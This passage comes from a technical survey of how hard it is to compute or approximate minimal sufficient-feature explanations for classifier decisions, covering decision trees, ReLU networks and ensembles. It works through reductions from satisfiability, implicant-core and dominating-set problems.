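Wäldchen and colleagues set the free features by uniform coin flips rather than drawing them from something closer to the training data, partly because realistic completions can hide what a classifier relies on. They describe a faulty boat detector that really recognises water. If every realistic image with a boat also has water around it, fixing the boat's pixels is enough to preserve the decision, so the boat looks like the reason. Completions that ignore this correlation preserve the decision only when the water stays fixed. However, real features are rarely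 independent, so Pr(S) is then measured on images the detector would not meet in practice, and a probability of 0.9 under coin flips does not estimate how often the explanation holds in use.

### Kozachinskiy's sharper statement

The reduction proves something stronger than a ratio between two sizes. In the example with 25,764 features, if the formula is unsatisfiable, every set that reaches probability 0.1 contains at least 25,601 of the features, so at most 163 can be left out.

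Kozachinskiy (2023), in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*, states the result of Wäldchen and colleagues in this form. For every ε > 0, it is NP-hard to distinguish two cases:

- some set of at most n^ε features preserves the decision with probability at least 1 − ε;
- no set of fewer than n − n^ε features preserves it with probability ε.

For example, let ε = 1/4 and n = 10,000. In the first case, ten features preserve the decision with probability 75%. In the second, no set of fewer than 9,990 features preserves it with probability 25% or more.

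This rules out even very weak guarantees. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can, on every network, return a set that omits slightly more than n^ε features and preserves the decision with probability ε whenever a tiny and highly reliable explanation exists. Such a set might contain 99.9% of the input and still usually fail to preserve the decision.

### Why decision trees need a different proof

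Kozachinskiy's own theorem shows that the same two cases are hard to distinguish for decision trees. A decision tree checks the value of one feature at a time, follows the matching branch, and outputs the label of the leaf it reaches. People often treat such trees as the standard example of an interpretable model.

The reduction from satisfiability cannot work here, because satisfiability is easy for decision trees. One can find an input with output 1 by searching for a leaf labelled 1 whose path has consistent answers, then setting the features to match them. A tree that computes an arbitrary formula φ would generally have to be exponentially large.

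Kozachinskiy starts from a version of the exact hitting set problem. An instance consists of clauses, each with k variables and no negations, and a setting of the variables to 0 or 1 satisfies a clause if exactly one of its variables is 1. For example, the clause {a, b, c} is satisfied by a = 1, b = c = 0, but not by any setting with a = b = 1. He relies on *The Complexity of Making Unique Choices* (Guruswami and Trevisan, 2005), which proves that, for a suitable k, it is NP-hard to distinguish instances where some setting satisfies every clause from instances where no setting satisfies more than about 37% of them. The proof for trees needs only a bound of 50%.

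A tree can exploit the large difference in the share of satisfied clauses. Reading every clause would make the tree too large, but it can use some of its features as random bits to choose one clause, then read the k variables in it. With M clauses, this takes depth O(log M), so the tree has polynomial size. The probability that it outputs 1 then reflects the share of clauses that a setting satisfies.

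The input is again all ones, so each variable is either fixed at 1 or left free. Kozachinskiy lets a free variable stand for 1 in the hitting set problem and a fixed one for 0. A clause is satisfied when exactly one of its variables is free. To test this, the tree takes the clause's variables and one extra feature z, and outputs 1 if exactly one of the variables is 0, or if all of them are 1 and z is 0. If exactly one variable is free and z is also free, the first case has probability 1/2 and the second 1/4, for a total of 3/4. Otherwise, the total is at most 5/8.

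Someone choosing which features to fix could also fix the bits that select the clause, steering the tree towards satisfied clauses. To prevent this, Kozachinskiy uses an odd number of selection bits and has the tree output 1 immediately when most of them are 0, consulting a clause only when most are 1. Fixing a selection bit at 1 makes the immediate output less likely, so steering lowers the overall probability of outputting 1. The highest achievable probability is at least 1/2 + (1/2)(3/4) = 7/8 if every clause can be satisfied, but is below 7/8 by at least order 1/√(log M) if at most half can be.

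That margin is too small for the theorem, so a larger tree runs about log M independent copies of this one and outputs 1 if the share of successes is close enough to 7/8. This moves the probabilities above 1 − κ and below κ, for any constant κ chosen in advance. Finally, Kozachinskiy adds the familiar long AND as an alternative by attaching a tree that computes it to every leaf labelled 0, which turns the difference in probability into a difference in size.

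Repetition raises the depth to O(log² M), and a tree of that depth can have M^(O(log M)) nodes. This growth is quasi-polynomial, which is faster than any polynomial but much slower than exponential. The theorem therefore assumes that no quasi-polynomial algorithm solves satisfiability, which is widely believed but is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. The stronger assumption is needed only because the margin shrinks. With a constant margin, a constant number of copies would be enough, the tree would have polynomial size, and the theorem would need only P ≠ NP.

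### From trees to networks

A hardness theorem for trees also applies to networks, because one can efficiently rewrite any tree as a network. Each leaf labelled 1 gets a ReLU unit that outputs 1 when the input gives every answer on the path to that leaf, and 0 otherwise. Every input reaches exactly one leaf, so the sum of these units is 1 for class 1 and 0 for class 0. The network has a single hidden layer and computes the same function of the same features, so every set S has the same Pr(S) in both models. An algorithm that achieves a good approximation factor on all networks would therefore achieve one on all trees. The reverse does not follow, because a small network may be equivalent only to a very large tree.

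Subercaseaux and colleagues make the same observation and restate the theorem for a user who specifies a probability of δ, within a small tolerance. They show that such a tolerance does make the problem tractable for linear models.

For networks, Kozachinskiy's theorem needs a stronger assumption than Wäldchen and colleagues do, so it does not improve on their result. But it shows more clearly where the difficulty comes from. On a tree, one can compute Pr(S) exactly by adding up the probabilities of the leaves labelled with the input's class. Counting completions and finding an input of a given class are also easy. Choosing the features is still hard, and would remain hard even with an exact, instant way to compute probabilities.

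### Why fixing another feature can lower the probability

Adding a feature to a probabilistically sufficient set can make it insufficient. Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that distinguishes cats from dogs and an image containing both. If the classifier labels the image "cat", fixing the cat's pixels supports that decision, but also fixing the dog's pixels weakens it.

With fair coins, an exact identity describes the effect. For a feature i outside S,

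Pr(S) = ½ · Pr(S with i fixed at its own value) + ½ · Pr(S with i fixed at the opposite value).

Fixing feature i at its input value lowers the probability of preserving the class whenever the opposite value would make that class more likely. Subercaseaux and colleagues give the example of a linear classifier with weights (5, 1, −3, 2, −1), a threshold of 5 and the input (1, 0, 0, 1, 1). Fixing only the first feature preserves the class with probability 1/2. Also fixing the fifth, which is 1 and has weight −1, reduces this to 3/8.

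The hardness proof by Wäldchen and colleagues depends, as they note, on the fact that fixing more features can lower the probability of preserving the class. Let φ = u1 AND NOT u2, with five copies of each variable. Fixing the copies of u1 preserves the class with probability at least 31/32. Fixing the copies of u2 as well makes φ false, and the probability falls to that of every free v being 1. If fixing more features never lowered the probability, then fixing all of φ's variables at 1 would make it true whenever any choice did, and that single setting is easy to check.

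Greedy removal, which drops features one at a time while the rest still suffice, can also miss the smallest explanation. In *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022) give an example with a three-feature tree that outputs 0 when exactly two features are 1, and 1 otherwise. At the input (1,1,1), the probability of keeping the same output is 5/8 with no features fixed, 1/2 with one or two fixed, and 1 with all three fixed. At a threshold of 5/8, the empty set suffices. But removing any single feature from the full set lowers the probability to 1/2, so the procedure stops and returns all three.

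Greedy removal fails by a wider margin when there are more features. Let a classifier on 20 features output 0 when exactly 19 of them are 1, and output 1 otherwise, and take the input of all ones. With no features fixed, the output is 1 with probability 1 − 20/2^20, or about 0.99998. Removing one feature from the full set lowers this probability to 1/2, so at a threshold of 0.9 greedy removal returns all 20 features, even though none needs to be fixed. If the classifier also requires a further feature t to be 1, the minimum set is {t}, but greedy removal returns all 21 features.

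In *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023) call a set of features locally minimal if no single feature can be removed. They use a separate term because such a set may not be irreducible in the probabilistic setting. Checking irreducibility requires considering the removal of several features together. Arenas and colleagues prove that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds an irreducible set for every decision tree and every threshold. For robust sufficiency, greedy removal finds an irreducible set for any decision tree in polynomial time.

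The proof by Arenas and colleagues uses a problem about formulas whose clauses have at most two literals. Given a setting of some variables, with the rest determined by coin flips, the problem is to decide whether some of the set variables can be unset without lowering the expected number of satisfied clauses. They show that this is NP-hard by a reduction from the clique problem. They then build a tree for which Pr(S) equals the expected share of satisfied clauses, so shrinking S corresponds to unsetting variables.

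Such cases may be rare in practice. Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, compute locally minimal sets for decision trees in polynomial time and find that most are irreducible. Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva put the share at 99.8%. These results cover only decision trees, where exact probabilities are available, and do not show how far an irreducible set is from the minimum size.

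A small change in the required probability can replace an explanation with another that shares no features with it. The same 2023 paper gives an example of a tree with three features, in which {3} preserves the decision with probability 0.70 and {1,2} with probability 0.75, while neither {1} nor {2} reaches 0.70. At a threshold of 0.70, the minimum set is {3}, but greedy removal ends at {1,2} if it tries to remove feature 3 first. At 0.75, {3} no longer suffices and {1,2} is one of the minimum sets.

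Averaging over inputs removes the problem. Bassan, Huang and Katz prove that adding a feature to S never lowers the mean of Pr(S) over inputs drawn from the distribution. In the tree of Arenas and colleagues, fixing one feature raises the mean from about 0.53 to 0.56, even though it lowers the probability at (1,1,1) from 0.625 to 0.5. Greedy removal therefore finds irreducible sets for the averaged problem. But a set that does well on average can still fail for the particular decision one wants to explain.

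## Hardness when every change to the other features must leave the decision intact

An algorithm that looks for a small robust set must choose which candidates to check and then check them. Checking even one candidate for robust sufficiency is coNP-complete, and either task alone is enough to make the minimum size hard to approximate. This matters in practice because a good verifier removes only the difficulty of checking. Below, the free features may take any binary values unless a smaller region is stated.

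### Networks where only the checking is hard

The following derivation is made here and uses nothing beyond padding. Let h be a formula on d variables, and suppose one wants to know whether h is a tautology (true under every setting), which is a coNP-complete problem. Define

f = x0 AND ( h(w1, …, wd) OR (v1 AND … AND vM) ),

where each w_j is the XOR of M features of its own. (An XOR is 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1.) The input to be explained is all ones, which has class 1 because every v is 1.

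Every sufficient set must contain x0, since f is 0 whenever x0 is 0. If h is a tautology, {x0} is enough. Otherwise, some setting of the w's makes h false. Suppose a set leaves at least one v free and at least one feature free in each block of M features. Flipping one feature flips an XOR, so the free features can give the w's any values, including those that make h false. Setting the free v to 0 then changes the class. A sufficient set must therefore contain x0 and either all the v's or a whole block, which is at least M + 1 features. The set of x0 and all the v's has exactly that size.

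If h has d variables, the network has N = 1 + M(d + 1) features, and the minimum set has either 1 feature or M + 1. With d = 10 and M = 1,000, the network has 11,001 features and the ratio between the two possible sizes is 1,001. With d = 100 and about the same number of features, M is 108 and the ratio is 109. As in the baseline case, setting M = d^c for a fixed whole number c ≥ 1/ε makes the ratio exceed N^(1−ε) for all large d, so no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the minimum size within that factor unless P = NP.

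The construction needs the blocks because if each w_j were a single feature and h were w1, then {x0, w1} would suffice, and the explanation sizes in the two cases would differ by only one feature. An AND of M features would work as well as an XOR, because a single free feature still determines the AND when the others are all 1. The AND also needs only one ReLU unit per block.

With a verifier that checks whether a set of features is sufficient, it is easy to find a minimum explanation for these networks. One query shows whether {x0} is sufficient, and if it is not, x0 and the v's form a minimum set. Even deleting features one by one, which requires no knowledge of the construction, ends at {x0} when h is a tautology and otherwise returns at most 11,001 features, about 11 times the minimum of 1,001.

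Restricting the permitted changes to a small ball does not make the problem easier to approximate in the worst case. If each feature may move by at most 0.01, the first layer of a network can multiply differences from the input by 100, so that the later layers receive values from 0 to 2 for a feature at 1. The rest of the proof is the same as for real-valued inputs, with the same units neutralising fractional values.

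### Choosing when checking is free

A multiplexer with 1,024 data features and 10 address features shows the other difficulty. The classifier outputs the data feature at the given address, and all the data features are 1 in the input. Fixing the 10 address features and the one data feature they select is sufficient, and no set of fewer than 11 features is. Fixing all 1,024 data features is also sufficient, because the address then makes no difference. This larger set is irreducible, because if any data feature is left free, it can be set to 0 and the address can select it.

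The deletion procedure ends with 11 features, the minimum, if it tries to delete the data features first, but with 1,024, about 93 times as many, if it tries the address features first. The verifier answers every query correctly in both runs. The better order is easy to see in this example, but finding one is hard in general.

The theorem behind that statement concerns the Shortest Implicant Core problem. An instance consists of a formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which is an OR of terms, each an AND of literals, and an implicant C, which is a set of literals that makes the formula true whatever values the other variables take. The task is to find the smallest subset of C that is still an implicant. In terms of explanations, C is a robustly sufficient set given in advance, and the task is to shorten it as far as possible.

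Umans proved in 1999 that this is Σ2P-hard to approximate within n^δ for some constant δ, where n is the total size of the instance. Dick and Umans (2009) explain in *Improved inapproximability factors for some Σp2 minimization problems* that later constructions by Ta-Shma, Umans and Zuckerman raised the exponent to 1 − ε for every ε > 0. That is the best possible up to lower-order terms, since returning C unchanged is within a factor of n unless the minimum is empty.

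The restriction to C matters for DNF formulas. *Completeness in the Polynomial-Time Hierarchy* (Schaefer and Umans, 2002), a catalogue of problems above NP, also lists the version that allows any implicant of a DNF formula. That version is complete for a class between coNP and Σ2P, so it is probably easier. An explanation of a particular decision is closer to the restricted version, because it can only use the input's own values.

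### How a disperser creates the gap

The hardness proof starts from the standard Σ2P problem of deciding whether a formula φ(x, y) has a setting of x that makes φ true under every setting of y. This problem doesn't involve size, so the proof has to ensure that a small sufficient set exists if there is such an x, and that every sufficient set is large if there isn't.

It does this by writing each setting of x as a set of new features. A disperser is a graph that assigns a few features to each setting so that any moderately large collection of settings together covers a large part of the features. Zuckerman (2007), in *Linear Degree Extractors and the Inapproximability of Max Clique and Chromatic Number*, used the same kind of graph to remove the randomness from Håstad's clique theorem. Umans (2006), in *Optimization Problems in the Polynomial-Time Hierarchy*, describes the sets of features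 as the words of an error-correcting code.

Suppose x has 20 variables, so about a million settings, and assign each setting a code of 30 features chosen at random from 1,000. A union bound shows that, almost certainly, the codes of any 100 settings together cover more than 500 features. So a set of 500 or fewer features can contain the complete codes of at most 99 settings.

Dick and Umans describe the parts of the reduction: a circuit that reads such an encoding, many copies of the y-variables, and a composition of the circuit with itself. In rough outline, the circuit reads the 1,000 features, all of which are 1 in the input, and 99 separate copies of y. It outputs 1 if more than 500 features are 1. Otherwise it lists the settings whose codes consist entirely of ones, and outputs 1 if φ is true for some listed setting together with that setting's copy of y.

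If a good x exists, fixing the 30 features of its code is enough. The circuit always outputs 1, because either more than 500 features are 1, or this x is on the list and φ is true for it whatever its copy of y contains. If no good x exists, fixing 500 or fewer of the features is not enough. When the free ones are set to 0, at most 99 settings of x are on the list. Each has some y that makes φ false, and because the copies of y are separate, all these values can occur at the same time. The circuit then outputs 0, so at least 501 features are needed. This argument would not work with a single shared y, since two settings might both be bad without any one y making φ false for both.

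The circuit also has to find the settings on its list quickly. With 20 variables, it could try all of the roughly one million settings. For longer settings, it could also give each initial segment of x a code and build the list one variable at a time. This multiplies the number of features by the number of variables, but larger codes make up for that loss.

The gap is 30 against 501, but n counts the entire instance, including the gates and the copies of y. Composition makes that overhead matter less. It replaces each of the 1,000 features with the output of another copy of the circuit, which has its own 1,000 features and y-variables. Forcing one outer feature to be 1 now requires 30 inner features in the first case and 501 in the second. The new circuit has a million features, and the minimum is at most 900 in the first case and at least 251,001 in the second. The ratio rises from about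 17 to 279, while the number of gates per feature barely changes. After enough rounds, the exponent depends almost entirely on the code.

In a good code, each setting needs few features compared with the total. Random graphs have this property, but the reduction must construct its graph efficiently and deterministically, so the exponent improved only when better explicit dispersers appeared. The last step turns the circuit into a DNF formula by adding a variable for each gate. The formula is true if the output variable is 1 or if some gate's variable is inconsistent with the gate's inputs. The implicant C consists of only the code features, so a solution may not use the y-variables or gate variables.

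### Copying the variables outside the core

A network explanation, by contrast, may fix any feature of the input, which can make it much shorter. For example, the multiplexer written as a DNF formula has one term per address. If C is the set of its 1,024 data features, no proper subset of C is an implicant, so the shortest core has 1,024 features. But a sufficient set that can also include address features needs only 11. Converting the formula directly into a network would therefore destroy the gap.

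Barceló and colleagues deal with this in their proof that the exact problem is Σ2P-complete. To decide whether a core of at most k literals exists, they make k + 1 copies of every variable outside C. They then form k + 1 versions of the formula, which share the variables in C but use different copies of the rest, and take the AND of all the versions. Any set of at most k features leaves all the copies in at least one version free. In that version, the set fixes only variables in C, so its features from C form an implicant of the original formula on their own.

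In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur use the same construction to conclude that the minimum robust set is Σ2P-hard to approximate within n^(1/2−ε). Their proof keeps k + 1 copies, which is too few because an approximation algorithm may return a set of k′ features, where k′ is much larger than k. Such a set can fix a feature in every copy, and then we can infer nothing about the core from it.

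In the multiplexer example with k = 10, the input has 11 copies of the 10 address features, all with the same values. Suppose we fix the same six address features in every copy, and the 16 data features that those addresses can still reach. These 66 + 16 = 82 features are sufficient, although the shortest core has 1,024. The answer to the exact question is still right, because 82 is more than 10, but the gap between 10 and 1,024 has shrunk to one between 10 and 82.

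The number of copies must therefore cover the size of the approximate answer, but c copies are enough, where c is the number of literals in C. Suppose an algorithm returns a sufficient set S.

- If S leaves some copy untouched, the features of S that belong to C form a core no larger than S.
- If S fixes something in every copy, it has at least c features, and C itself is a core no larger than S.

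Either way, one can efficiently turn S into a core of at most the same size. Every core is also a sufficient set for the network, so the smallest core and the smallest sufficient set have the same size. With c copies, the multiplexer's minimum goes back up to 1,024.

If the formula has m variables, the network has

N = c + c(m − c)

features, which is at most n². An approximation factor of N^(1/2−ε) on the network would give a factor of at most n^(1−2ε) for Shortest Implicant Core, which is Σ2P-hard. The theorem that Bassan, Eliav and Gur state is therefore correct once the number of copies is changed. Their extension to real-valued inputs works here too, since it leaves the sufficient sets as they were.

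The AND of several DNF formulas is no longer a DNF formula. This is an obstacle for simpler models, but not for neural networks, which can compute any circuit. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) report a technical gap in earlier proofs for DNF formulas and give a new reduction from Shortest Implicant Core. They use it to show that finding the exact minimum is Σ2P-complete for voting ensembles of decision trees and of linear models. For a single tree, checking whether a set of features is sufficient is easy and the exact problem is only NP-complete, so it is the voting that makes checking hard.

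### Whether the exponent 1/2 is real

A theorem that excludes only approximation factors of N^(1/2−ε) does not rule out an algorithm with a factor of √N. Assuming P ≠ NP, the checking argument already rules out such an algorithm if it runs in ordinary polynomial time, but not if it can call a verifier.

A hardness bound with exponent 1/2 can be tight. Dick and Umans study the problem of selecting terms from a DNF formula so that the result is equivalent to the original and has as few literals as possible. They assume that the formula depends on all of its variables. They prove that approximating the minimum within n^(1/2−ε) is Σ2P-hard, and they give a randomized algorithm with an NP oracle that achieves a factor of order n^(1/2). If the formula has at least √n variables, the algorithm returns it unchanged, because any equivalent formula must mention every variable and so has at least √n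 literals. If it has fewer, the algorithm repeatedly picks the term with the fewest literals per newly covered satisfying setting. The approximation factor of this greedy method grows with the logarithm of the number of settings, and that logarithm is less than √n because there are fewer than √n variables.

That algorithm doesn't give a useful guarantee for explanations. A sufficient set is also a kind of cover, because for every input of another class it must contain a feature on which that input differs from x. But there can be nearly 2^N such inputs, and the natural logarithm of 2^N is about 0.69N, so the greedy algorithm's guarantee is barely better than the one we get by returning all the features.

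Other evidence, however, suggests that protecting the outside variables need not square the size of the instance. According to Schaefer and Umans, finding the shortest implicant of a Boolean circuit, with no core specified, is Σ2P-hard to approximate within a factor of n^(1−ε). The exponent is close to 1 even though the solution may use any variable, just as an explanation may use any feature. The result doesn't transfer directly to explanations, because an implicant may use either value of a variable and so need not agree with any particular input.

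In fact it need not. The next argument, also made here, replaces the copies with an error-correcting code. Copying gives each outside variable c separate representatives. It is more economical to compute the outside variables as XORs of a common pool of features. For two outside variables y and z, take three features and let

y = u1 XOR u2 and z = u2 XOR u3.

Fixing any one of the features u1, u2 and u3 still lets y and z take all four combinations of values. For example, if u2 is fixed, u1 controls y and u3 controls z. Giving y and z separate blocks of two features each would require four features for the same protection.

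For q outside variables, a table of zeros and ones defines the XORs, with one row per outside variable and one column per feature. If some features are fixed, the others can still produce every setting of the outside variables unless a combination of rows has all its ones in the fixed columns. The rows generate a linear code, whose minimum distance is the smallest number of ones in any such combination. If the minimum distance is at least c, the outside variables can still take every setting when fewer than c features of the pool are fixed. A sufficient set that fixes fewer than c of them must therefore contain a core, and one that fixes c or more can be exchanged for C. The minimum is again the size of the shortest core.

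Coding theorists can efficiently construct codes whose length is a constant multiple of q and c. With such a code, the number of features in the network is proportional to n instead of n². Polynomially many ReLU gates can compute the XORs, so the network remains of polynomial size. For example, with 100 variables in C and 100 outside, copying produces 10,100 features. The Gilbert–Varshamov bound, a standard existence result, shows that a suitable code exists with a pool of 450, for a total of 550.

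Approximating the minimum robust set within N^(1−ε) is therefore Σ2P-hard for every ε > 0, and the 1/2 is an artefact of copying.

### What a perfect verifier would change

Suppose a verifier instantly and correctly answers whether any given set of features is sufficient, and produces a class-changing completion when it is not. This verifier is an oracle for NP. If a polynomial-time algorithm could use it to find sufficient sets within a factor of N^(1−ε) of the minimum size on all networks, then every Σ2P problem could be solved in polynomial time with an NP oracle. The polynomial hierarchy, in which each level is defined by giving an NP-style search an oracle for the level below, would then collapse to the class of problems solvable this way. Complexity theorists consider this very unlikely.

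With a perfect verifier, deleting features one by one would quickly give an irreducible set, but on some networks that set will be far larger than necessary. No method that makes polynomially many further queries will reliably find a set close to the minimum size. Σ2P-completeness already implied this for finding the exact minimum. Whether the search becomes easier when the smallest set is known to have only a few features is a question for parameterized complexity.

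The gap also limits what anyone can prove about a set after finding it. Suppose a tool returns 1,000 features along with a certificate that every sufficient set has at least 500. A user would then know that the explanation is at most twice the minimum size, without having to trust the search. Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its second level, not every network has a short certificate that gives a lower bound within a factor of N^(1−ε) of the true minimum and can be checked efficiently with a perfect verifier. This holds however long the certificates take to produce. If every network had one, the networks in the reduction without a small sufficient set would have short proofs of that fact. Every "no" answer to a Σ2P problem would then have a short proof that is easy to check with an NP oracle, and the hierarchy would collapse.

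For particular inputs, a tool may still find a good lower bound. For example, if a verifier finds 50 contrastive sets, no two of which share a feature, then every robustly sufficient set has at least 50 features. But on some networks, any bound of this kind is smaller than the true minimum by a factor of nearly N, unless the hierarchy collapses.

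## Hardness when the smallest set is very small

These theorems may matter less if useful explanations have few features, since it would then be enough to find a small set whenever one exists. If checking a set is quick, we can try all the small ones, but the time this takes grows rapidly with the size of the set. An image of 784 pixels has about 80 million sets of three pixels, which a computer that checks a million sets per second gets through in 80 seconds. Sets of five take 28 days, and the roughly 2×10^22 sets of ten would take some 700 million years.

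The number of sets of k features chosen from n grows roughly as n^k. The main question is whether an algorithm can be much faster than trying them all when the smallest set is small.

A small minimum does not make the problem easier if it is hard to check whether a set of features is an explanation. On the networks built above from a formula that may be a tautology, approximating the minimum size is hard even when the minimum is a single feature. A stricter test of the reply uses a network on which a set can be checked with a single run, so any difficulty must come from choosing the features.

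### Fixed-parameter algorithms

A fixed-parameter algorithm runs in time at most T(k)·n^c, where T is any computable function and c is a constant that does not depend on k. Trying all sets doesn't qualify, because k appears in the exponent of n. With k = 10 and n = 784, an algorithm that runs in 2^k·n² steps takes about 630 million steps, far fewer than trying all sets would take.

FPT is the class of yes-or-no problems that have a fixed-parameter algorithm. Evidence that a problem lies outside FPT comes from reductions that run in fixed-parameter time and keep the new parameter below some function of the old one. W[1] contains the problems that reduce in this way to finding a clique of k vertices. W[2] contains those that reduce to finding a dominating set of k vertices, where every vertex outside the set has a neighbor in it. FPT lies inside W[1], which lies inside W[2], and most researchers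 believe that all three differ. They use the assumption that FPT and W[1] differ to rule out fixed-parameter algorithms, just as they use P ≠ NP to rule out polynomial-time algorithms.

One can also settle for an approximation. A fixed-parameter algorithm approximates within a factor of F(k) if, whenever a sufficient set of at most k features exists, it returns one with at most F(k)·k features. F may be any computable function, even 2^(2^k), as long as it does not depend on n. If F(3) were 100 and a three-feature explanation existed, the algorithm would return at most 300 features, whether the input had a thousand or a billion.

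### A network built from a hitting set problem

A hitting set problem consists of a family of sets, and a solution is a collection of elements that includes at least one from every set. To turn it into a network, let the elements be features and give each set e in the family one hidden unit,

h_e = relu(1 − sum of the features in e).

The network outputs class 1 when the hidden units sum to at most 1/2. On binary inputs, h_e is 1 if every feature in e is 0, and 0 otherwise. The all-ones input therefore has class 1.

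At this input, a set S is robustly sufficient exactly when it hits every e. If S contains a feature of e, that feature stays at 1, so h_e stays at 0 whatever values the other features take. If S contains no feature of e, setting all the free features to 0 makes h_e equal to 1 and changes the class, so each e is a contrastive set.

The argument works unchanged if features can take any value from 0 to 1. It also works for a small ball if differences from the input are scaled up as before, which here requires no extra layer.

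Setting every free feature to 0 is always the worst case, so one run of the network checks whether a set is sufficient, and a verifier would not help. Robust sufficiency is therefore the same here as baseline sufficiency with the all-zeros baseline, and the two versions are equally hard.

For an example, take a cycle of six vertices, numbered in order, and let the family consist of the closed neighborhoods, that is, each vertex together with its two neighbors:

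{6,1,2}, {1,2,3}, {2,3,4}, {3,4,5}, {4,5,6}, {5,6,1}.

The network has six features and six hidden units, one for each set of features to be hit. For example, relu(1 − x6 − x1 − x2) corresponds to {6,1,2}. Each feature is in only three of the six sets, so no single feature is enough. The set {1,4} hits all six, so it is a minimum set. The set {1,3,5} also hits all six, and it is irreducible because it misses {6,1,2} without 1, {2,3,4} without 3, and {4,5,6} without 5. Deleting features in the order 2, 4, 6 therefore stops at {1,3,5}, which has three features instead of two.

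As on the earlier networks, the ratio can be far larger. In a star, where one central vertex is joined to all the others, the center alone is sufficient, but the outer vertices also form an irreducible set.

Hard cases need hidden units that read many features, because there is a fixed-parameter algorithm when every unit reads only a few. To find a solution of at most k features, the algorithm picks a unit with none of its features chosen yet. The solution must include one of that unit's features, so the algorithm tries each in turn, repeating this step up to k times. If each unit reads at most d features, the algorithm examines at most d^k combinations, which is 59,049 for d = 3 and k = 10.

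### From dominating set to explanations

A set of vertices dominates a graph exactly when it hits every closed neighborhood. The construction therefore turns a graph on n vertices into a network with n features and n hidden units whose sufficient sets are the graph's dominating sets. Each set keeps its size, so any result on approximating the smallest dominating set also applies to the smallest sufficient set of these networks.

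Karthik C. S., Laekhanukit and Manurangsi (2017) prove the main such result in *On the Parameterized Complexity of Approximating Dominating Set*. Unless FPT = W[1], no fixed-parameter algorithm approximates the smallest dominating set within a factor of F(k), for any computable F. The question had been open since the late 1990s, and a standard textbook listed it among the "most infamous" in the field. Earlier work had either excluded only constant factors under the same assumption or needed a stronger assumption that already has a gap built in.

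The network above turns the theorem into a result about explanations, which is derived here. Unless FPT = W[1], no fixed-parameter algorithm can always find a robustly sufficient set of at most F(k)·k features when a ReLU network with one hidden layer has such a set of size k. The same holds for baseline sufficiency. In particular, under the same assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can keep the size of its explanations below any fixed function of the minimum size.

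Stronger assumptions give sharper limits on running time. The Exponential Time Hypothesis states that satisfiability with three literals per clause takes exponential time. Assuming this hypothesis, Karthik C. S. and colleagues rule out running times of T(k)·n^(o(k)), where the exponent of n grows more slowly than k. A stronger version of the hypothesis rules out n^(k−ε) for every k ≥ 2 and every ε > 0. If that version is true, trying all sets of k features is close to the fastest method, even when a set F(k) times the minimum size is acceptable.

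Recent work on explanations seems to contain no explicit theorem of this kind for sufficient sets of input features, though there are parameterized results on finding circuits inside a network. The inapproximability theorems of Bassan, Eliav and Gur and of Bassan, Huang and Katz are about polynomial-time algorithms and do not treat explanation size as a parameter. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) does, but it studies finding an exact minimum explanation, and for models whose logic is transparent, such as decision trees and rule lists. It gives a general method for encoding problems such as minimum hitting set into a class of models.

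The approximation result also extends to one of their models, the decision set, which is a collection of if-then rules with a default class for inputs that match no rule. The 6-cycle network is equivalent to six rules of the form "if x6, x1 and x2 are all 0, output 0", with default class 1. Any hitting set problem can be written this way, with one rule per set. So even for decision sets, which people often choose because they are easy to read, no fixed-parameter algorithm approximates the smallest explanation within F(k) unless FPT = W[1].

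### Why greedy selection is compatible with this

Greedy selection starts with no features and, on the hitting set network, repeatedly adds the one that hits the most sets not yet hit. It doesn't need a list of the sets, because when the chosen features are 1 and the rest are 0, the sum of the hidden units is the number of sets not yet hit. The algorithm can therefore try each remaining feature and add the one that lowers this sum the most.

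Suppose the network has m hidden units and the minimum set has k features. Those k features hit every remaining set between them, so at least one of them hits a share of 1/k or more. After t steps, at most

m(1 − 1/k)^t < m·e^(−t/k)

sets remain. This is below 1 once t reaches k·ln m, so greedy selection returns at most k·ln m features, rounded up. For m = 10,000 and k = 2, that is 19 features. On the 6-cycle it finds a minimum set: whichever vertex it takes first, the opposite vertex hits the other three sets.

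The greedy algorithm achieves a logarithmic approximation factor in polynomial time on the same networks for which no F(k)-approximation is possible. This is not a contradiction, because ln m is not a function of k. If k stays at 2 while the network grows, the greedy bound grows without limit, from 19 features for 10,000 hidden units to 28 for a million and 42 for a billion. An F(k)-approximation would have to return at most 2·F(2) features for all of these networks.

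The comparison also shows that the theorem excludes little at ordinary sizes. For networks with up to a million hidden units of this kind, ln m is at most 13.8, so greedy selection never returns a set more than 14 times the minimum size. Greedy selection therefore achieves F(k) = 14 up to that size. The proof by Karthik C. S. and colleagues excludes a factor that grows with n, but only as (log n)^(1/poly(k)), where poly(k) is some polynomial in k.

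*On the Approximability of Parameterized Minimum Monotone Satisfying Assignment* (Guruswami, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites a later bound by Lin, which rules out approximation within a factor of (log n / log log n)^(1/k) in time n^(o(k)). With n = 1,000,000 and k = 10, this factor is about 1.2. It is still open whether the factor can be raised to match the greedy algorithm's log n, and whether the assumption can be weakened to FPT ≠ W[2], under which only constant factors are known to be impossible.

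Karthik C. S. and colleagues cite a theorem by Dinur and Steurer that approximating dominating set within a factor of (1 − ε)·ln n is NP-hard, so greedy selection is essentially the best polynomial-time method for these networks.

Having one hidden layer is not enough to ensure the logarithmic guarantee. The padded networks for baseline sufficiency also have one hidden layer, but approximation within a factor of n^(1−ε) is NP-hard for them. They contain negated variables, so switching a feature from 0 to 1 can change the class from 1 to 0, which never happens in the hitting set network.

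### Deeper monotone networks

A monotone circuit uses only AND and OR gates. At the all-ones input, the worst completion again sets every free feature to 0, so S is robustly sufficient exactly when the circuit outputs 1 with the features in S at 1 and all others at 0. A minimum sufficient set therefore corresponds to a satisfying assignment with the fewest ones.

The hitting set network computes an AND of ORs. Stacking the same kind of unit gives deeper circuits. For an AND of ORs of ANDs of ORs:

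- The first hidden layer has a unit relu(1 − sum) for each innermost OR, which outputs 1 if the OR is false.
- In the second, a unit of the same form for each inner AND outputs 1 if none of its ORs is false.
- In the third, a unit for each outer OR outputs 1 if none of its ANDs is true.
- The network outputs class 1 if the third layer sums to at most 1/2.

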